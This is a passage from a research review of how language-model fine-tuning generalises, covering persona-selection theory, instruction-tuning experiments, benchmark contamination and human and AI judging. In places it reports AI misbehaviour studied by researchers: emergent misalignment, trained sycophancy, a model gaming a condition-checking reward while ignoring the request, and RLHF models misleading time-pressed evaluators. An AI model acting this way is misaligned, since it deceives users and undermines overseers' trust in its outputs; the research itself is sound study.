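The largest gap is that the formula predicts nothing about prompts outside the training set. The objective averages over training prompts, so it contains no reward or penalty for any other prompt. But the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that improves an answer about cooking will also change answers about tax. Whether the tax answers improve depends on how the model's use of those parameters overlaps between the two subjects.

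### A mixture of writers

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of writer, including patient teachers, forum cranks and people compiling exam questions. To continue a passage well, a model has to pick up which kind it is dealing with. The latent-variable account expresses this as a weighted sum:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here c is a kind of writer or document, called "latent" because the text does not name it. The weight p(c | x) is the probability of c given the prompt x, and p(y | x, c) is the probability that the text continues with y given both x and c. If fine-tuning mainly shifts the weights, and does so for all prompts at once, then training on good answers about cooking will also improve answers about tax.

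The shift can be fast. Suppose helpful writers start with 5% of the weight (odds of 1 to 19) and are 20 times as likely as the rest to write the kind of answer in the training set. Under Bayes' rule, one example raises their weight to 51%, two to 95% and three to 99.8%. Three will probably not be enough in practice, because real training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly and real examples repeat much of the same evidence. Still, a model should need far fewer examples to identify a writer than to learn a skill.

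The best-developed version of this theory concerns prompts with worked examples, where the parameters do not change. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) consider a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Gandhi's, and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". No ordinary document reads like this, since a biography would go from Einstein's nationality to his occupation, not to Gandhi's nationality. But each example fits the pattern of a biography, and a model that recognises the pattern will continue with "Polish".

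In one mathematical model of in-context learning, each pretraining document has a hidden "concept" that governs which words tend to follow which. As examples are added to the prompt, the language model's predictions provably approach the best possible, provided that each example reveals more about the prompt's concept than the unnatural joins between examples obscure. Under that condition, the weight of every other concept shrinks exponentially. The proof assumes that the language model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that the prompt's concept occurs in it.

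Xie's team also trained small models on artificial documents built from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. It did not rise when the pretraining documents shared a single concept, or when the prompts used concepts absent from pretraining. The second failure corresponds to the case where an answer's probability starts at zero, so examples cannot raise it. The models were not ideal reasoners, since reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10% to 40%.

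These were toy models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) has since set out a Bayesian account for large models. It also covers steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it runs. Applying the idea to fine-tuning is a further step, because training can change how each writer writes as well as how much weight each one has.

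### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, building on ideas they credit to earlier writers, argue that a base model learns to simulate a great many characters, or personas, and that post-training narrows down which one appears in the assistant's turn. Each training example counts as evidence about this character. It adds weight to versions of the character that would have given the answer in the example and takes weight from the rest. One can then predict how the assistant will handle a new request by asking what such a character would do.

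This account predicts that two ways of training an assistant to keep its instructions confidential will have different side effects. Training it to say that it has no instructions would work, but a character who says this is a liar, so the assistant should become more willing to lie about other things. Training it to say that it cannot share its instructions should not have this effect.

Some of the support for the persona account comes from models' internal activity. Tools that pick out concepts in a base model's internal activity usually still work after post-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that a simple classifier could read emotion from the internal activity of base models as well as instruction-tuned ones, and takes this as support for the account. The result is consistent with the persona account, but also with any other theory in which pretraining supplies most of the concepts.

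Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. Their account allows for the assistant slipping out of character, and for new abilities such as using Anthropic's format for calling software tools, which no writer in the pretraining text could have known. They consider the strictest version, in which fine-tuning only reweights what the base model would predict, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

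In one of their experiments, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across many variants of this test, its base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The assistant's preferences don't affect a coin flip, so post-training should not have changed a pure predictor's forecast. It had affected text that was not in the assistant's voice.

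Critics of the account doubt that it is falsifiable. A reader commenting on the forum copy of the post *the persona selection model* discussed emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, behaves badly in general. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for the account because malicious people are especially likely to write such code. The reader pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm, so the theory could also have explained the model staying well behaved.

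One of the post's writers replied that the training examples were much more blatant than ordinary carelessness, and that the theory requires only that malice become more common than it was before training. Bayes' rule supports the second point, because an example raises the probability of any type of writer, however rare, that was more likely than average to produce it. But the reply defends only the predicted direction of the effect. Predicting its size would require measuring how likely each type of writer is to produce the examples, and the critic's request for predictions made in advance is reasonable.

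In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on answers about one subject that contained either unsafe advice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate), then measured how often the trait appeared in other subjects. After they rescaled the rates to stretch out values near 0% and 100%, the rates for each pair of subjects fell close to a single line across models and training settings. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth well for sycophancy (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

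If training mostly turns a single trait up or down, one would expect a shared line. But for unsafe advice, the line also depended on which layers the team trained. With training on medical questions and testing on home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when the team changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when it changed only the last three. Once the models had learned the behaviour well, two that were equally unsafe on medical questions could therefore differ on home repairs. Shifting weight between writers cannot by itself explain this difference, because both models had seen the same evidence about the writer. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

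*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises another objection. It accepts the persona account for current models but argues that the account will fail once reinforcement learning takes a model beyond anyone described in its pretraining text, because there will be no suitable character to select. A commenter answered that traits built up earlier in training would probably persist. Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could weaken their account. They had not noticed it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they had not measured this.

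### Results that would count against the theory

If fine-tuning mainly selects among writers that the model can already imitate, a small amount of data should make a base model follow instructions, including kinds that the data does not cover. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a strong form of this claim. The hypothesis would be doubtful if every new kind of task needed its own large set of examples, or if general helpfulness kept rising steadily as developers added more data of the same sort. Success with little data would be weaker evidence if the task were simple enough to learn from scratch, so the best comparison is with an equally simple task that is absent from pretraining.

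Most of the base model's abilities should also survive fine-tuning, because reweighting the writers doesn't change what each one knows. A lower test score after training is not enough to refute this. The alignment tax that OpenAI found could mean that the model had lost a skill, or only that it now tended to answer in a style that scored poorly on the test. If no prompt and no number of attempts could bring the skill back, that would be strong evidence that the model had lost it. The theory would also have missed something important if a tuned model reliably solved problems that its base model never solved in a very large number of attempts.

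Finally, if the latent-writer account is right, traits should spread beyond the subjects in the training examples, along with other traits that usually accompany them in human writing. A model trained to admit uncertainty about medicine should also admit uncertainty about history more readily. The account would be much less convincing if such training regularly changed only the medical answers, or if traits spread according to shared vocabulary rather than the kind of person who has them. Traits could sometimes stay within the trained subject, since a writer can be careful about medicine and careless about history, but such writers should be rarer and take more evidence to select. For a fair test, researchers would need to estimate from the base model which traits go together and publish their prediction before training.

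## Experiments on tasks held out of training

If fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities that a base model already has, training the model on some types of task should also improve its performance on others. Researchers began testing this at scale in 2021. They sorted existing datasets by type of task, rewrote each example as an instruction with an answer, and held some types out of fine-tuning.

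### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups. For each group they tested, they trained a separate model on the other groups. When they tested natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out the paraphrase datasets because those were too similar. They wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review was positive. They called the tuned model FLAN.

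Three similar projects followed. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained one much smaller model, T0, and held out four task types at once. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors and used them to train Tk-Instruct. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) applied FLAN's method to PaLM, Google's largest model at the time.

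| Model | Parameters | Trained on | Held out | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 137 billion | 62 datasets, minus the groups left out | One group at a time | Beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets |
| T0 | 11 billion | 39 datasets | Four task types | Matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 757 English tasks | 12 categories, including 119 English tasks | Scored 62.0, against 45.0 for GPT-3 and 52.1 for InstructGPT |
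| Flan-PaLM | 540 billion | 1,836 tasks | Four benchmarks | Scored 9.4 points higher than PaLM on average |

Flan-PaLM's test was less strict than the others because it held out particular benchmarks, not whole kinds of task. For example, the training data and the test both contained many multiple-choice questions. FLAN's result of 20 out of 25 is also slightly inflated, because its team used labelled examples of each task to choose the best template. Sanh's team didn't select prompts this way and reported the median over all of them.

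FLAN's base model could already translate, and instruction tuning raised its scores about as much as putting five worked examples in the prompt. On French to English, the base model scored 7.2 with only an instruction and 34.7 with the examples, while FLAN scored 35.5 with only an instruction (on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation). On Romanian to English, the three scores were 9.7, 37.5 and 36.8. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that involved common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to. Many of these tasks amount to finishing a sentence, which the model already practises in pretraining, so an instruction adds little.

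Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT, a model 16 times its size, should also be interpreted with care. The scores use ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, and the test instructions had the same layout as Tk-Instruct's training data. T0, which was trained on prompts in a different style, scored 32.3, barely above its base model's 30.2. InstructGPT was trained to handle customers' requests, and on those requests people preferred it to models tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets.

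### The number of tasks, the size of the model and the wording

A greater variety of training tasks helped in all of these projects. Average scores on three held-out groups of tasks kept rising as Wei's team increased the number of training groups from one to seven, although adding sentiment analysis made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of training tasks brought a similar improvement, up to all 757. Adding more examples of the same tasks did not bring similar gains, as scores levelled off at 64 examples per task. A model with 770 million parameters and 757 training tasks scored 48.0, about the same as one with 3 billion parameters and 128 tasks (48.4).

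The effect of model size is less clear. In the FLAN experiments, instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity. Later results don't fit this explanation well. T0's method also worked at 3 billion parameters, and Wang's team found that performance improved with every increase in size from the smallest model they tried.

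Sanh and colleagues offered two other explanations. Their base model, T5, had first been trained to fill gaps in text, which often prepares a model for fine-tuning better than next-token prediction does. Their prompts were also more varied, including one written as a website administrator asking whether two posts are the same question and can be merged. The first explanation is incomplete, because the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM also improved, though it had been trained only to predict the next token. FLAN's result for small models therefore seems to come from its particular data and training rather than from a general minimum size.

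The two teams' results also disagree on a second point, whether more prompts per dataset help. Wei's team found that ten templates per dataset worked hardly better than one. When Sanh's team went from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7, median scores rose on 8 of 11 held-out datasets, and scores varied less between prompts on 7. Variety of wording may explain this difference too, because a model may learn little more from ten similar templates than from one.

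Steady performance across different wordings is useful to users in itself. Sanh's team gave GPT-3 ten wordings of one inference task with two possible answers. GPT-3 got 58.8% right with the wording from its own paper, but its median score with the other nine was 53%, close to guessing.

### Do the models follow the instruction or learn the answer format?

A model could improve on a held-out task without using the instruction much. If it learns to answer "yes" or "no" where the base model would have rambled, it will get about half of the yes-or-no questions right by chance. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this with a 770-million-parameter version of Tk-Instruct in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*

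In one study, researchers first removed most of the meaning from the task definitions. For classification tasks they kept only the list of permitted labels, and for most others they deleted the whole definition. Models trained and tested with these stripped definitions did almost as well as models given the full ones. In another test, the researchers kept the definitions but trained the model on worked examples whose answers had the right form but were wrong. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training examples per task, but with 200 the correct examples worked slightly better.

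Training the model on one example per task raised the share of its answers that were valid labels from 27% to 97%, and its accuracy from 13% to 43%. A program that picked a valid label at random got 42.6%.

These are serious results, but the models in both experiments had another way to work out the task. Those with stripped definitions still had two worked examples, and those with wrong examples still had the definition. Wang's team had tested the parts separately on a 3-billion-parameter model. It scored 45.0 with a definition and no examples, compared with 21.2 with only a short label for the dataset and task category. Some of this difference could come from format, because a definition often lists the possible answers. But two worked examples already show the format, and adding the definition to them raised the score from 49.3 to 54.3.

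FLAN's developers also trained versions without instructions. One version, trained only on inputs and outputs, averaged 37.3 on four held-out task groups, against 55.2 for FLAN, but it was given instructions for the first time during the test. A fairer comparison is with a version that was given the dataset's name instead of instructions in both training and testing. It averaged 47.0.

Other results from Kung and Peng support the same reply. When they restricted T0's answers to valid labels, its accuracy rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, well above guessing. T0 had learned something about the tasks, but badly formatted answers had hidden it. They also tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a broad set of machine-written instructions. Removing the task definitions lowered its score on tasks that require writing from 44.4 to 34.8, but lowered its classification accuracy only from 45.1%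 to 41.7%.

Learning the answer format therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement in small models on classification tasks, especially after little training. It accounts for less when the answer is a translation or a paragraph, which a model can't get right by picking from a list. Kung and Peng tested no model above 7 billion parameters and none trained with RLHF, so their result is weak evidence about how today's assistants use instructions. It does show that a score on a held-out classification task means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing.

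### Requirements the training did not cover

People often attach conditions to a request, such as a word limit or a phrase to include. IFEval, a popular test of whether models follow such conditions, uses 25 kinds that a short program can check. By 2025 many models scored above 80% on it, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Developers had also begun to generate training data from IFEval's list of conditions.

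Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new conditions to test whether the skill carried over to them. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires words at a set interval to be in another language, such as every fifth word in French. They added the conditions to 300 unpublished prompts from chatbot users and called the test IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

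The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that models had learned IFEval's conditions and not the general skill. Overfitting is probably part of the cause, but the team also deliberately chose hard conditions, and did not test people or untrained models to measure how much harder the new ones were. Training on a third set of conditions was a better test, and it helped. The team wrote 29 more conditions, none of them in IFBench, combined them with IFEval's, and applied RLVR to a version of Tülu 3 that had been through SFT and DPO.

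| Version of Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Plus RLVR on varied conditions | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Plus RLVR and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The wider training closed about a third of the original gap between the two tests. Training with up to five or six conditions per prompt also worked better than training with fewer, even though IFEval's prompts contain at most three and IFBench's at most two. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model whose training included the lower range.

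The last column shows that the training also lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to judge general answers, by 12 points. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have missed this drop and seen a clear improvement. The reward came only from the condition-checking program, so the model learned to satisfy the conditions while neglecting the request. In one case, the prompt contained a sales problem about a flower shop and asked for certain words to appear, and the model repeated those words without solving the problem. Adding a reward model's score for the whole answer restored most of the general quality but lost most of the progress on IFBench.

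IFBench covers only conditions that a program can check and that apply to the whole answer. *LIFT* (2026) adds conditions that apply to one part of an answer and conditions about the answer's content, which are closer to what people ask for.

### Whether a task is really unseen

A task held out of fine-tuning may still have appeared in pretraining, and this caution from Hupkes and colleagues applies to all of these experiments. Sanh's team pointed out in 2021 that many websites consist of trivia questions with their answers, which is training data for answering trivia questions. Since then, developers have begun to put such material into pretraining deliberately. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) lists Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo among the models with instruction data in their pretraining. The developers of Gemma and Llama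 3 chose their mixtures of pretraining text partly by checking which ones raised benchmark scores.

One study compared 56 base models released before and after November 2023. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, the newer ones scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test. The older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to half a point. The newer models had apparently already received most of this practice during their original training.

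The newer models were better at taking multiple-choice tests, and their advantage did not come mainly from memorised answers. On two other tests, where a model scores each possible answer separately, they did no better than the older models, but they did much better when the researchers presented the same questions as a list of lettered options. This skill resembles the format learning that Kung and Peng described, except that the models acquired it before fine-tuning began.

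Choosing pretraining text to match a test can by itself have a large effect on test performance. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), models trained on text selected to match a set of benchmarks needed 21% of the compute to do as well as models trained on unfiltered text. Selecting text for a single benchmark raised scores on it but often lowered scores on others.

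Test questions can also get into the training data in rephrased form. FLAN's developers looked for runs of about 13 words that appeared in both the test examples and the pretraining text, and found no sign that such overlap had raised scores much. This kind of search misses rephrased questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for them in all of the post-training data and 1% of the pretraining text of Olmo 3, an open model. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems in CodeForces. The 13-word method would have removed 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones. No other standard filter removed more than 6.5%.

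Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Its scores rose by about 20 points on both halves, including the one it had not seen. Scores on a related set of detective puzzles did not move, but Olmo was close to guessing on those, so a modest improvement might not have shown. Even when reworded puzzles made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team estimated for real training data, scores on unseen MuSR puzzles rose by 10 to 11 points. The team had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so this is an estimate of what could happen and does not prove that published MuSR scores are inflated. But it does mean that keeping the exact test questions out of training is not enough to prevent inflated scores.

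Some developers now check whether training tasks overlap with test items in meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact match, by near-duplicate search and by an assessment of meaning. These checks can rule out overlap in the new training tasks, but not in the data used earlier to train the base model.

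### What a held-out result can establish

Comparing a tuned model with its own base model avoids part of this problem. Both were trained on the same pretraining text, so that text alone can't explain why the tuned model does better on the same prompts. FLAN, T0 and Tk-Instruct all outperform their base models on most of their held-out tasks, which is good evidence that instruction tuning carries over to kinds of task outside its own data. It is weaker evidence that the model has learned a new task, since tuning may only make abilities from pretraining easier to use, as FLAN's translation scores suggest. Comparisons between different models, such as T0 and GPT-3, don't control for differences in pretraining text.

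The result also depends on how closely the training and test tasks are related, and the names of task types are a rough guide to this. Sanh's team held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to natural language inference, which they were also testing. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn from experience on business tasks, describes two ways the choice of training tasks can make results misleading. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an agent may improve merely by reusing a template. If they have nothing in common with the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn. The benchmark's designers therefore state in advance which parts of each test task have a counterpart in training and what has changed. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 didn't identify these correspondences, so they can show that abilities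 carried over but not precisely which ones.

Most of the tasks in these experiments also came from research datasets with short answers that a program can grade. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted help with drafting and brainstorming, and to evaluate those responses, researchers have to ask people which ones they prefer.

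## Studies in which people judge the answers

Before OpenAI trained InstructGPT, it tried human feedback on a single task, summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train language models with RLHF. They then asked people to choose between a model's summary and the one written by the post's author. People preferred the model's summary 61% of the time when it came from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 43% of the time when it came from a supervised model ten times that size.

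Part of this success came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered their win rates by about 5 points, to about 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The reward model was also more biased towards length than people were. When someone had improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 62.6% of the time.

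The team then gave the same models news articles to summarise, without training them on any news. On a seven-point scale, the larger feedback-trained model scored almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned with SFT on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. It also clearly beat the models trained only to imitate Reddit summaries. This is good evidence that feedback on one kind of material can carry over to another. The news-trained model was a fairly weak baseline, though, because people preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summaries used to train it.

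### InstructGPT on customers' requests

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, and tested it on prompts from customers who had supplied none of the training data. The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better with a carefully chosen few-shot prompt, but InstructGPT still won 71% of the comparisons. A good general-purpose prompt therefore closed only part of the gap. (A prompt written specially for each request might have closed more.)

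The test prompts came from customers, who had written them for early InstructGPT models. This could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 on "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a supplied text, where the answer should use only information in the prompt. It did so in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

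To test whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of the contractors who supplied its training data, OpenAI hired a second group who had produced none of it. The second group preferred InstructGPT about as often as the first did. OpenAI also divided the original contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Both results show that the training carried over to new individuals, but they are weaker evidence that it carries over to new kinds of people, because the second group came from the same hiring companies as the first.

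The evidence on code and languages other than English, both rare in the fine-tuning data, is much weaker because the team looked only at examples. InstructGPT seemed to answer questions about code more reliably than GPT-3, which needed careful prompting. But in one published example, InstructGPT's explanation of the purpose of a list in a program was not quite right.

### Academic tasks and real requests

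OpenAI also fine-tuned two copies of the largest GPT-3, one on the FLAN dataset and one on T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Both versions did better than GPT-3 with a bare instruction, but only about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and worse than OpenAI's own SFT model, which was trained on fewer than 13,000 prompts.

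A model can do well on many held-out academic tasks and still be a poor assistant. Ouyang and colleagues note that academic datasets favour classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They add that researchers find it hard to assemble inputs as varied as those that real users type.

InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because its training prompts came from the same source as the test prompts. Tk-Instruct had a similar advantage when it beat InstructGPT on academic tasks. The two results suggest that fine-tuning helps most with requests that resemble the training data, even when the particular task is new. OpenAI's team concluded that the most general model would learn from both kinds of data.

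### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some tasks, an effect called the alignment tax. Its scores fell below GPT-3's on answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. The reward was based only on answers to customers' prompts, so it didn't penalize changes that harmed other abilities.

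OpenAI reduced this drop in test scores, known as the alignment tax, by mixing passages from the pretraining data into the RLHF training. The reward model steered the model towards answers people liked, while the passages trained it to keep predicting ordinary text well. Scores rose on all the affected tests, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still lagged on DROP, SQuAD and translation. A stronger KL penalty worked less well, since it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

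Contractors liked the model about equally whether it was trained with or without the pretraining passages. Their judgments didn't reflect losses that showed up on ordinary academic tests, probably because customers seldom asked for the kinds of tasks in those tests.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found a different pattern in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which applied RLHF to models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The small models scored much lower than their base models. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher on average than their base models when given only an instruction, and about the same when given worked examples. Size can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's model was larger still and lost performance. The two teams also had only one test in common,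 HellaSwag.

Losses of this kind still occur. When Pyatkin and colleagues used RLVR in 2025 to train Tülu 3 to meet checkable writing conditions, the model's score for general answers fell by 12 points. The loss seems to depend on what the training rewards as well as the model's size.

### Helpful answers and harmless ones

Bai and colleagues collected two kinds of comparison. In one task, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which the team then treated as the worse of the two. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. This makes sense because a refusal is usually a bad answer to a harmless request but a good answer to a request for help planning a bank robbery.

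Training on both sets together largely solved the problem, especially for large models. But a reward model trained only on judgments of helpfulness did not learn which answers people find harmless. A high win rate on ordinary requests is therefore poor evidence of how an assistant will handle dangerous ones.

### Crowds and AI models as judges

Public websites called arenas now collect human judgments on a far larger scale. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The sites also use the votes to rank models on leaderboards.

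In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1.26 million votes cast on one such site, Chatbot Arena, between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote, which suggests that better models elsewhere had raised people's standards.

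The records contain no prompt text, so harder prompts could explain some of the rise, although the rise persisted after the researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty. Either way, comparing the share of satisfied users across years is risky, whereas choices between two answers were much more stable.

Such choices can still depend on presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes on answers in French from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They adjusted for which models wrote the answers and for other features of the text. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to about 53%. The same difference in variety of vocabulary went with 17% higher odds, and the same difference in length went with 8% higher odds.

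These effects are small in a single vote, but they change the rankings. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. It isn't clear that the adjusted ranking is better, because a well-organised answer may really be more useful. Adjusting for formatting alone slightly lowered the ranking's agreement with all seven ability tests the researchers checked, though every difference was within the margin of error.

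To separate style from substance, a researcher has to vary the style and keep the content the same. Soumik (2026) did this in *Judging the Judges* for AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. Some pairs showed the same content as plain prose and with headings, bold text or similar formatting. Others showed an answer and a padded version of it. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

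| AI judge | Preference for formatting | Preference for length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is very small, but the gap is large. The bias towards length varied more between models. When the longer answer was more complete, all five models usually chose it. The order of the two answers, which had strongly affected earlier AI judges, made almost no difference. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may have other biases.

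On 400 comparisons that people had already judged, the best AI set-up matched their verdicts 71.0% of the time. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, although the two figures come from different tasks and Soumik counted ties as a separate verdict. Even when agreement rates are similar, people and AI judges can make different kinds of errors. If people disagree at random, their errors largely cancel out over many comparisons. An AI judge's consistent bias towards bold text does not cancel out, so an assistant trained on its verdicts will probably use more bold text.

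### Whose preferences

A win rate also depends on who is judging. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Two or more people rated each answer on five qualities, such as helpfulness and toxicity, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. Even a one-point difference on a five-point scale counted, so this figure overstates how deeply they disagreed. Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and people aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than younger people did.

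The researchers then fine-tuned models on ratings from different groups, and the models behaved differently. How the researchers handled disagreement between raters mattered more than which group they chose. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. A developer who asks only one contractor about each comparison, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, can't detect such disagreement.

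People can also choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers to everyday prompts. The researchers generated the answers with a model and selected them to contrast religious and traditional values with secular ones, and personal freedom with economic or physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 leading models nearly all leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, and matched only 41% of people's preference scores. Some of the variation among people may be due to chance, because each score averages a handful of choices.

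Developers usually collect preferences by sampling several answers from a model and asking people to pick one. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security. Someone who wanted such an answer could not pick one, so the reward model could not learn that preference. When researchers instead asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

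*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of people's choices reflect a stable preference, some reflect a weak one that depends on how the question is worded, and some reflect none. If so, part of what the reward model learns will be noise, and hiring a more representative group will not be enough.

### Errors that judges miss

People judging answers can reward only what they notice. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers with broken web links, and they agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

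The reward model learned the same weakness. In one test, it scored a confident explanation of American presidential elections far higher than an honest admission of ignorance, although the explanation contained several errors, including the number of electors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people working under a time limit approved more of a small model's answers after RLHF, even though hardly more of the answers were correct. A rising win rate can therefore mean that a model has become more useful, more persuasive, or both. Evaluators can separate the two by measuring correctness directly when questions have checkable answers.

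### Optimising too far

Even if people judged perfectly, a reward model would only approximate their judgments. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers, with progressively weaker KL penalties, against the same reward model. People liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model's predicted preference kept rising.

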